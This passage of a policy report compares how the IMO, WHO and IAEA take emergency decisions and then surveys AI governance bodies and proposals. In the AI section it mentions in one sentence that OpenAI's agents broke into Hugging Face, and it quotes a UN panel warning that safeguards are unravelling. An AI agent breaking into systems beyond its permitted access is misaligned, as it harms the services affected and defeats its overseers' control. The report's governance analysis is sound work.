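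BIMCO considers the acceptance procedure crucial to understanding the outcome, but the procedure probably cannot explain it alone, because members already expected tacit acceptance to apply when they approved the draft by a wide margin in April. The American threats look like the larger change since then, although many more states also voted in October.

### How 57 votes stopped the measure

On 17 October, states voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the session for a year, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* by DNV, a company that certifies ships. The committee did not vote on the framework itself.

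Article 16 requires a two-thirds majority only for adopting an amendment. IMO committees take their other decisions, including adjournments, by a simple majority of the members present and voting. With 106 votes cast, adjourning required 54 votes, while adopting the framework would have required 71.

Only parties to Annex VI may vote on amending it, whereas IMO describes ordinary committee decisions as open to its member states in general. A state that is not a party to the annex could therefore apparently help postpone an amendment on which it had no vote.

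The vote to adjourn does not show that the framework would otherwise have passed. The 49 states that wanted to continue were far short of two thirds, and at least fourteen of the 63 that had supported the draft in April were not among them. If the 57 that voted to adjourn had all voted against the framework, it would have failed easily, since 36 votes against would have been enough. But some of them may have wanted more time, or preferred not to choose between the framework and American retaliation, and adjournment let them avoid a yes-or-no vote. Adjournment also kept the text under consideration, which a defeat might not have done.

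The session had the legal power to act, and IMO had circulated the text on time, but neither fact obliged the members to vote. A rule requiring a vote on emergency proposals by a set date would have prevented the adjournment, though the members might then have rejected the proposal.

The adjournment also delayed an unrelated measure that the session was due to adopt, an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic where ships will have to burn cleaner fuel. The committee adopted it at its regular session in spring 2026. It will enter into force on 1 September 2027, sixteen months after adoption, and the limits will apply twelve months later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

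### The session that did not resume

IMO (2025) announced after the vote that the extraordinary session would reconvene in twelve months and that members would work towards consensus in the meantime. In March 2026, however, the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework. The regular session that spring kept the framework under consideration but allowed members to propose changes. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), the extraordinary session would resume on 4 December, "subject to confirmation" by the regular session earlier that week.

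Under this condition, members had to agree to resume before they could vote on anything. A working group met in the last week of November to prepare a compromise but did not agree on a text (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). When the regular session opened on 30 November, IMO extended it to include 4 December, the day reserved for the extraordinary session, which remained adjourned. The extension ruled out adopting the amendments, because IMO had circulated them only for the extraordinary session (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

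According to Ship & Bunker, some delegations at the working group had also raised a new legal objection, that a scheme with mandatory payments does not belong in Annex VI. This is partly the old dispute over acceptance in another form. Article 16 requires an amendment to an annex to relate to that annex's substance. If the framework needed a new annex, it could enter into force only with explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, holding half of the world's tonnage. Supporters can point out that IMO already regulates ships' greenhouse gas emissions through Annex VI, under measures from 2011 and 2021. But those measures concern ship design and efficiency, so they are weaker precedents for payments into a fund.

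The talks ended on 4 December without a deal, and any carbon price will now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) counted this as members' second deferral of the decision. Members approved an outline for further negotiation, but it would weaken the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two sets of emission targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund.

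Such a compromise may win votes, but it restarts part of the legal timetable. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that members could make editorial changes without delay, but that substantive ones "have to be recirculated for six months before adoption". The original text had already been circulated for that period, so a resumed session could have adopted it immediately if two thirds had supported it.

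Members plan to meet again in April 2027. If they agreed on a revised text then and IMO circulated it at once, they could adopt it in October 2027, and it could enter into force in February 2029, nearly two years later than originally planned. Tonga doubts that they will meet even this timetable. In a statement attached to the draft outline and quoted by Carbon Brief, it warned that the text was "simply delaying the major fights" until the next session.

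## The World Health Organization: emergencies declared in days, advice that does not bind

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency without calling its members together, because its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, makes that decision himself. He declared one in May 2026, two days after laboratories identified a rare Ebola virus in central Africa. He could then advise every government on how to respond, but his advice was not binding, and the United States began turning travellers away the day after the declaration.

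The WHO Director-General's authority to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, outbreak rules that bind nearly every state. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopted the current version in 2005 and has amended it since.

### Duties to report, freedom to respond

The strictest duties in the regulations concern information:

- **Notification.** Under Article 6, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. It must then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and other details.
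- **Verification.** If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a news report, and asks about it, the state must give a first reply within 24 hours (Article 10).
- **Reasons.** A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them by more than a day, must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its public health grounds, unless WHO recommended the measure (Article 43).

An annex limits a government's discretion over what to notify. It must always notify even a single case of smallpox. For most other events, officials answer four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the event. The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, so a state that is slow to recognise an outbreak can report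 it late and still meet the deadline.

Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". He must consult the state where it is happening, but that state cannot veto the decision. He also takes advice from an Emergency Committee, a panel of experts he selects from a standing roster, but its advice does not bind him. In July 2022, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although his committee had failed to agree on whether to declare one.

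The Director-General can then issue temporary recommendations under Article 15, for example on screening travellers or tracing contacts. Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines these as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless he extends them, and they cannot continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. The Security Council's trade ban on Iraq had no such expiry date.

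A government may go further than WHO recommends. Article 43 requires the extra measures to rest on scientific evidence and to restrict travel no more than reasonable alternatives would. The government must also take WHO's advice into account, much as parties to the whaling convention must give due regard to non-binding resolutions. In February 2020, Habibi and other global health lawyers argued in *The Lancet* that many Covid-19 travel restrictions violated this article. A government could answer that little evidence exists in the first weeks of an outbreak, and that the article lets it choose its own level of protection. WHO can ask a state to reconsider a measure but cannot overrule it.

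### Seventeen days in May 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO picked up reports of unexplained deaths in a gold-mining area of Ituri, a province in the northeastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Laboratories identified the Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, on 14 and 15 May. By 16 May, officials had counted eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital.

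WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May, after consulting both governments but before any Emergency Committee had met. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May. He had waited for the committee's advice during an earlier Ebola epidemic in the same region. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* notes that he declared that emergency in July 2019, only after the committee's fourth meeting and almost a year into the outbreak.

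Seventeen days passed between the first reports and the recommendations, and a quicker declaration procedure would have saved a few days at most. Confirmation came weeks late because health workers had tested for a more common type of Ebola, according to CBS News' *Uganda closes its border with Congo over Ebola outbreak* (2026).

In its statement of 17 May, WHO urged countries without cases not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. It said closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to move staff and supplies. The formal recommendations, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), were worded more mildly. In them, WHO did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry "at the time", and it asked states to report any travel measures they took.

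### How many governments follow the advice

Tedros declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel or trade. WHO then searched official reports, government statements and the media for restrictions. In its situation report of 7 February, it counted 72 states that had imposed them. Only 23 had reported their measures to WHO directly. The rest, about two thirds, had apparently not reported as Article 43 required, although some may still have been within the 48-hour deadline or had measures too mild to need reporting.

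The UN's tourism agency found that all 217 destinations it reviewed had restricted travel by 20 April 2020. This is weaker evidence of whether governments followed WHO's advice, because by then the virus was spreading almost everywhere and many governments were also confining people to their homes.

Some governments had also departed from WHO's travel advice before Covid-19. In 2017, Rhymer and Speare examined the travel policies of 196 parties to the regulations during the West African Ebola epidemic and found that 58 had exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations. About 70 per cent had not, which suggests that most governments follow the advice when the danger seems distant.

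The record from 2026 is less systematic. The American entry ban took effect on 18 May and covered most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. A week later, AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026) listed formal entry bans by the United States, Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda. Canada also suspended visas for residents of the three African countries, according to Tasamba's *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Uganda, which WHO had praised for its openness about its own cases, closed its border with Congo on 27 May. These lists come from news outlets and probably miss some measures, so they cannot show that compliance was better than in 2020.

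On 11 October the United States extended its Ebola travel measures for another 30 days, five days after a senior Ugandan health official had said that his country was free of the disease (Sekyi, 2026, *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*). American officials pointed to continuing travel between Congo and Uganda. The notice did not cover Kenya, although Kenya had just confirmed its first case, in someone who had travelled from Congo through Uganda. The United States later barred anyone, including its own citizens, from boarding a flight to the country if they had been in Congo within the previous 21 days, according to The Standard's *US tightens Ebola travel rules, pours millions Into African response*.

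The IHR Emergency Committee met again on 18 August, and Tedros issued new recommendations on 24 August, as the first set reached its three-month limit (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). WHO (2026) announced another update on 27 November.

### Would binding advice work better?

Non-binding advice can be issued quickly because little depends on whether governments accept it. States let one official declare an emergency, even over his own experts' doubts, because they know he cannot order them to do anything. If his recommendations were binding, states would almost certainly want a vote first or a right to object, and the process in May 2026 would have taken longer than seventeen days.

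Defenders of the present system also argue that it makes governments more willing to report outbreaks. WHO depends on the affected state for samples and case numbers, and a government that expected its report to lead to binding orders might hide or play down the outbreak.

But the freedom to ignore WHO can discourage reporting too. In November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and other countries began banning flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill in detecting variants. In May 2026, Tedros warned that travel restrictions could discourage countries from reporting Ebola cases openly, as Tasamba reports. The reporting argument is therefore a good reason not to impose orders on the state that reports an outbreak, but a poor reason to leave other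 states free to penalise it. A binding limit on their restrictions would reduce the harm a state risks by reporting honestly.

Critics of non-binding advice point to early 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had asked for, concluded in 2021 that after the declaration of 30 January too many governments had waited to see what would happen, and it called February a lost month. Governments had been warned and advised how to prepare, but many acted only when their hospitals began to fill. It is unclear whether a legal duty would have made them act, because most of the 72 states that restricted travel had not yet met the much easier duty to report their restrictions, and they faced no penalty.

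WHO's travel advice may also have been wrong, or at least too sweeping. Chinazzi and colleagues (*Science*, 2020) used a model of global travel to estimate the effect of the travel restrictions around Wuhan, where the epidemic began. The restrictions delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but they reduced the number of cases carried to other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. After that, even a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from China would have had little effect unless countries also reduced transmission at home. On these results, a travel ban could gain a government a few weeks, which helped mainly if the government used them to prepare. A binding rule against travel bans would have ruled them out before anyone had the evidence to judge them.

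The content of travel advice is therefore a bad candidate for a binding order in the first days of an outbreak. The duty to give reasons is a better candidate because it takes a government very little effort, it does not depend on WHO being right, and publishing the reasons would show when a government had none for its ban.

### Regulations that bind unless a state opts out

WHO can also make binding rules, but more slowly. Article 21 of its constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations by simple majority on five subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, the regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within a set period. Silence counts as consent, as it does at the IMO, but at WHO a rejection exempts only the state that makes it and cannot block the regulations for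 everyone.

The Covid-19 pandemic prompted the latest amendments to the health regulations. WHO's Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's work, urged members to consider changes in January 2022, according to Berman (2024). Negotiations nearly collapsed over money, fairness and how to monitor compliance. On 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's session, the Assembly adopted a much-reduced set by consensus in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). WHO then spent more than three months aligning the six language versions before formally notifying states on 19 September 2024. The amendments entered into force exactly a year later, about fifteen and a half months after adoption and more than three and a half years after the Board's request.

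An extraordinary session could shorten this only a little. WHO must send states a proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly considers it, and the amendment enters into force twelve months after states are notified of its adoption. The practical minimum is therefore sixteen months. In 2022 the Assembly halved the second period from 24 months. However, WHO seems to have applied its circulation rule more flexibly than the IMO. It sent out the original proposals in late 2022, and members adopted the rewritten text without waiting another four months. Some critics called this a breach of the regulations.

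The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The text published by the Council of the EU defines this as an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid and better coordinated international action. Tedros considered the new level in May 2026 and found that Ebola did not meet it. If he had declared a pandemic emergency, the recommendations that followed would still not have been binding.

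The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, just before the deadline, saying they threatened its sovereignty. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a report by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The older regulations bind WHO's members and any outside states that choose to join, so it is doubtful whether the United States still owed WHO an explanation for its Ebola restrictions. Canada accepted the amendments, but they entered into force there only on 19 May 2026, two days after the Ebola declaration. Governments were therefore working under different versions of the rules during the same emergency.

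### The special session of 2021 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Many governments wanted a new treaty as well as amended regulations. In May 2021 the Assembly decided to hold a special session that November, only the second in its history, to consider whether to negotiate the treaty. The session ran from 29 November, four days after the announcement of Omicron, to 1 December. Members agreed to set up a negotiating body open to all of them and gave it until May 2024 to produce a text.

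They could hardly have done more, because the agenda covered only whether to negotiate, and no draft existed. Even a finished treaty would not have bound any state at once. Under Article 19 of WHO's constitution, the Assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but each state must then accept it through its own constitutional process. Unusually, Article 20 requires every member to take steps towards a decision on acceptance within eighteen months, and to give WHO its reasons if it does not accept.

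The negotiators missed their deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. It adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. To reach agreement, members had postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Under the annex, countries would quickly supply samples and genetic data in return for fairer access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines.

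Under the annex, manufacturers that join the system would sign contracts promising WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests during a declared pandemic emergency, with at least half of that share donated. The Director-General's declaration would trigger these duties without a new vote by states. The agreement also bars WHO from requiring vaccination or lockdowns, so the Director-General's advice to governments would remain non-binding.

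States cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026). They were supposed to finish it by May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and genetic databases should take part. Some delegations told him that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush.

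A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text, though negotiators reported "significant progress". Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. Members have again promised to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). If they do, governments will be able to sign the agreement about five and a half years after the special session. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and only after sixty have done so.

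## The International Atomic Energy Agency: two treaties five months after Chernobyl

Ratification can take only months. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments negotiated two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the first entered into force six months and a day after the explosion. The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its members meet every year in a General Conference, and a Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states, supervises its work in between. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, by contrast, the parties to a later nuclear treaty took almost four years to consider an amendment, and then adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

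### From the accident to a binding duty

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

In May, the Board asked for draft treaties on early warning and on emergency assistance. Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts. They worked quickly partly because the Agency had published guidelines on both subjects shortly before the accident. The General Conference held a special session from 24 to 26 September and adopted both treaties on the last day, five months after the accident. The early warning treaty entered into force a month later, on 27 October.

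That last stage was short because the final clauses of the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) required the consent of only three states, with or without reactors. A state could consent by signature alone, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day the General Conference adopted the text. The Convention entered into force after a thirty-day wait.

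The low threshold made a large difference. Under the same rule, the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism would have been in force before the attacks of 11 September 2001, though only for the four states that had joined by then.

Signatories could also declare that they would apply the Notification Convention provisionally until it entered into force for them. Twelve did so on signing, including the Soviet Union, China, Britain and both German states. The Soviet Union, where the accident had happened, therefore promised to give warnings from the day it signed. But the IAEA considered that these declarations had only "de facto" effect, because the Convention did not provide for provisional entry into force. On that view, the Soviet Union had announced what it would do without taking on a legal duty. In 2021, however, the International Law Commission concluded that provisional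 application normally creates binding obligations.

A low threshold does not make the remaining states ratify sooner. In October 1986, the Convention fully bound only three countries, of which only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power plants. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, Australia ratified in September 1987, Austria in February 1988 and Algeria in 2004. Afghanistan signed on the first day but is still not listed as a party. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

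The Convention can be amended just as quickly. If a majority of the parties request a conference, it can open thirty days after the invitations go out. Two thirds of all parties can adopt an amendment, which enters into force thirty days after three states consent to it. An agreed change could bind those three states in little more than two months.

### Why the Assistance Convention took four months longer

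The United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has the same rules on consent, waiting time and provisional application, but it entered into force only on 26 February 1987, ten months after the accident. Norway was the only state to consent by signature on the first day. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats in international organisations, followed on 26 January. Only four of about sixty signatories had consented by then, according to the IAEA's notice of entry into force, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987).

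Denmark and Czechoslovakia signed both treaties on the same day but immediately bound themselves only to the one on notification, probably because the Assistance Convention affects national law much more. A state that receives help must give foreign personnel immunity from arrest and prosecution, exempt them from taxes and deal with compensation claims against them. Many governments would need to consult a parliament before promising that. The final clauses allowed states to consent quickly, but the subject of the treaty still influenced how many did.

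### What the negotiators left out

The duty to notify applies only when radioactive material may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention sets no radiation level at which the duty begins, so the state that has the accident must first judge for itself whether the duty applies. It must then notify others "forthwith", but unlike WHO's health regulations, the Convention sets no deadline in hours. The Convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including reactors on warships. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall under a separate article, under which states "may" report them but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to report such accidents voluntarily.

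The Convention also has no inspection system or penalties. A party can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but states may opt out of this when they join. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France did so when they signed. So did Czechoslovakia, one of the three countries whose consent brought the Convention into force.

The Assistance Convention's central duty is even weaker. A state that receives a request for help must "promptly decide and notify" whether it can provide any and on what terms, but it may always refuse. It may also opt out of the rules on immunities and compensation.

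Neither treaty required anyone to make a reactor safer. Governments addressed that in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), adopted eight years after Chernobyl. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of 17 states with a working reactor, and entered into force 28 months after adoption. The higher threshold took longer to meet but ensured that the treaty applied from the start to many of the states whose conduct mattered. A duty to warn requires little of a government until it has an accident, which probably explains why the 1986 treaties moved so quickly at least as much as the rule that only three states had to consent. Negotiators on AI could hope for similar speed with a duty to report serious incidents, but hardly with a limit on training that would cost their companies money.

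### The extraordinary meeting after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. At their regular meeting that April, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety called an extraordinary one. They could have met again within six months, since Article 23 requires a meeting in that time if a majority of the parties support a state's written request. They instead chose August 2012, more than seventeen months after the accident. They wanted national reports on its lessons first, and the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) noted that a full analysis could take several years.

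Sixty-four of the 75 parties attended. Within a week, they revised by consensus three documents that guide how states report on their reactors and review one another's reports. Switzerland and Russia had also proposed amendments to the Convention itself. Article 32 lets an extraordinary meeting adopt an amendment by consensus or, by a two-thirds vote, send it to a diplomatic conference. The parties were not ready to change their duties, so the meeting did neither and passed the proposals to a working group, which was to report in 2014.

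In December 2013, Switzerland formally proposed requiring states to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The crucial sentence also applied these objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements". In April 2014, two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference within a year.

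The conference met in Vienna for one day, 9 February 2015. A working group under Rafael Mariano Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, had already concluded that the amendment could not win consensus. The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the declaration contains a "political commitment", so it created no new treaty duty.

The Declaration keeps much of the Swiss content in softer language. New plants "are to be" designed to avoid large or early radioactive releases. At existing plants, states are to make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", and the principles guide states only "as appropriate". But the parties asked one another to apply these principles immediately and to report their progress in their next national reports.

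The Declaration may have some indirect legal weight. Article 6 of the Convention already requires "all reasonably practicable improvements" when a plant that existed when a state joined needs upgrading. Since all parties at the conference accepted the Declaration, a state could cite it to explain what that duty now involves. But a reluctant government could easily point to the words "as appropriate" in reply.

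### Why the amendment failed

Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that it would get stuck in parliaments during ratification. They had a point, because even an adopted amendment could enter into force only after three quarters of the parties, or 58 of 77, had ratified it, and it would then bind only the parties that had ratified it.

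This cannot have been the whole reason, because the parties could have adopted the Declaration for immediate use and the amendment for later. Money and control over national policy seem to have mattered more. Diplomats quoted by Swissinfo said the initiative would have forced operators to invest more in safety. The United States generated the most nuclear power of any country, and Russia exported the most reactors. A European diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* said that for opponents it was "a matter of national sovereignty".

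Article 32 allows two thirds of all parties (52 of 77) to adopt an amendment if efforts at consensus fail, so the voting rules did not give the two powers a veto. But the parties agreed in advance that the conference would proceed by consensus, which allowed any party to block the amendment. Russia's delegate welcomed this commitment to consensus in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015).

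Supporters had reasons to accept this. If they had outvoted the United States and Russia, neither would probably have ratified, and the stricter rule would not have covered many of the reactors it was meant to improve. Grossi warned the conference that a "two tiered" safety system would be a clear loss. The 1986 rule of three consents would have brought the amendment into force sooner, but it would have created that split.

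### What the Board can demand from a state

The Board of Governors has a power that the General Conference and the safety meetings lack. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA that let its inspectors verify their nuclear material. If information from the state and routine inspections is not enough, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to places the state has not declared.

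If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. It can do so even while the two sides are in formal dispute. The decision needs a simple majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto. The state accepted this procedure when it concluded the agreement, so the Board's decision can create a duty at once rather than just make a request.

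The Board has few means of enforcing such a duty. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, when the Board finds that a state is breaking its safeguards obligations, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not act, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials the Agency supplied. The state can also lose its rights as a member. A government that runs its own weapons programme can withstand these measures, and trade sanctions must be imposed by the Security Council or individual states.

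### North Korea, February 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military.

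The Board began a closed meeting on 22 February and examined American satellite photographs. On 25 February, sixteen days after Blix's request, it declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to comply.

On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, so its obligations continued in the meantime. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. The Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its obligations. China abstained rather than vetoing it.

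North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. The special inspection never took place. A 1994 agreement with Washington froze the country's plutonium production but put off determining what it had produced before. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In September 2026, Grossi said North Korea's weapons programme was continuing in violation of Security Council resolutions, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

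The Board's procedure partly worked. In seven weeks, the Board turned a technical disagreement over samples into a formal finding that every government could see. But it could not open the sites, and a faster meeting would not have changed that.

### The Board and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Recent sessions on Iran show the same limits. On 12 June 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. The Board held special sessions on 16 and 23 June, but it has no power to order a state to stop an attack.

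The Board met just as quickly when the United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026. Russia requested a special session that day, and the IAEA scheduled it for the morning of 2 March, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تعقد جلسة خاصة بناء على طلب من روسيا* (2026). The Board already had a regular session planned for 2 March, so the request brought the discussion forward by a few hours at most.

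On 10 June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. Iran's safeguards agreement already required both, so the resolution added pressure to meet an existing duty. Vindobona's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) notes that Iran had for nearly a year refused access to the sites bombed in June 2025.

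Three months later, Grossi told the General Conference that the Agency had carried out only one inspection in Iran in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant in June. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) also quotes him saying that the Agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors, so Iranian refusals were not the only obstacle. At the same conference, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the Board had taken the step needed to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council's earlier orders already required Iran to cooperate with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of those orders in September 2025, but Russia and China deny that the orders are in force.

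## Draft AI agreements and the AI bodies that exist now

At the end of 2026, no international AI body can issue an order that binds a state. The existing bodies study, discuss and recommend. The fullest draft treaty would let one official tighten the limits on AI training for every member state on the day of the decision. However, its emergency clauses are short, and some could fail if governments disagreed.

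### What the existing bodies can decide

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The Convention's Conference of the Parties could meet quickly in an emergency, because Article 23 has the organisation's Secretary General convene it whenever necessary, and whenever a majority of the parties asks. But the Conference can only consider amendments and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the Convention. An amendment takes effect about three months after every party has accepted it, so a single party can block it.

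Article 16 of the Convention comes closest to an emergency measure. It requires each state to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the state decides for itself. The Convention also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Convention therefore probably would not cover a dangerous training run in a private laboratory.

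The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss civilian AI. The Panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control on 21 September 2026 (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a release by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, quotes the Panel's warning that current safeguards are "unravelling". Neither UN body can adopt rules, but in an emergency the Panel could supply facts to a body with the power to act, such as the Security Council.

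The United States and China have started their own talks. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel may help each government learn of an incident sooner, but neither can use it to order the other to act. They could still negotiate a new agreement through it and bind themselves by signature, without waiting for other states.

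Other governments want a standing institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September, warns that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, pose serious risks unless properly managed. It urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Straits Times counted 20 countries and the EU behind the Call, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The difference may be because the Call remained open for further endorsements.

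The Call's proposal to convene states when AI reaches a capability threshold would, in effect, let a test result trigger an extraordinary session. Under the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state requesting such a session needs the support of a third of the members, a step that an automatic trigger would remove. But the Call does not specify who would measure the capability or what the states could decide once they met. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

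Orders to AI companies therefore come from national and regional authorities. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. That power applies to the European market, so it would not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. Aguirre wants every country to immediately adopt licensing, liability rules and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. National laws of this kind could take effect without a treaty, and a future treaty would need them to apply to companies.

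### The limits in the Scher draft

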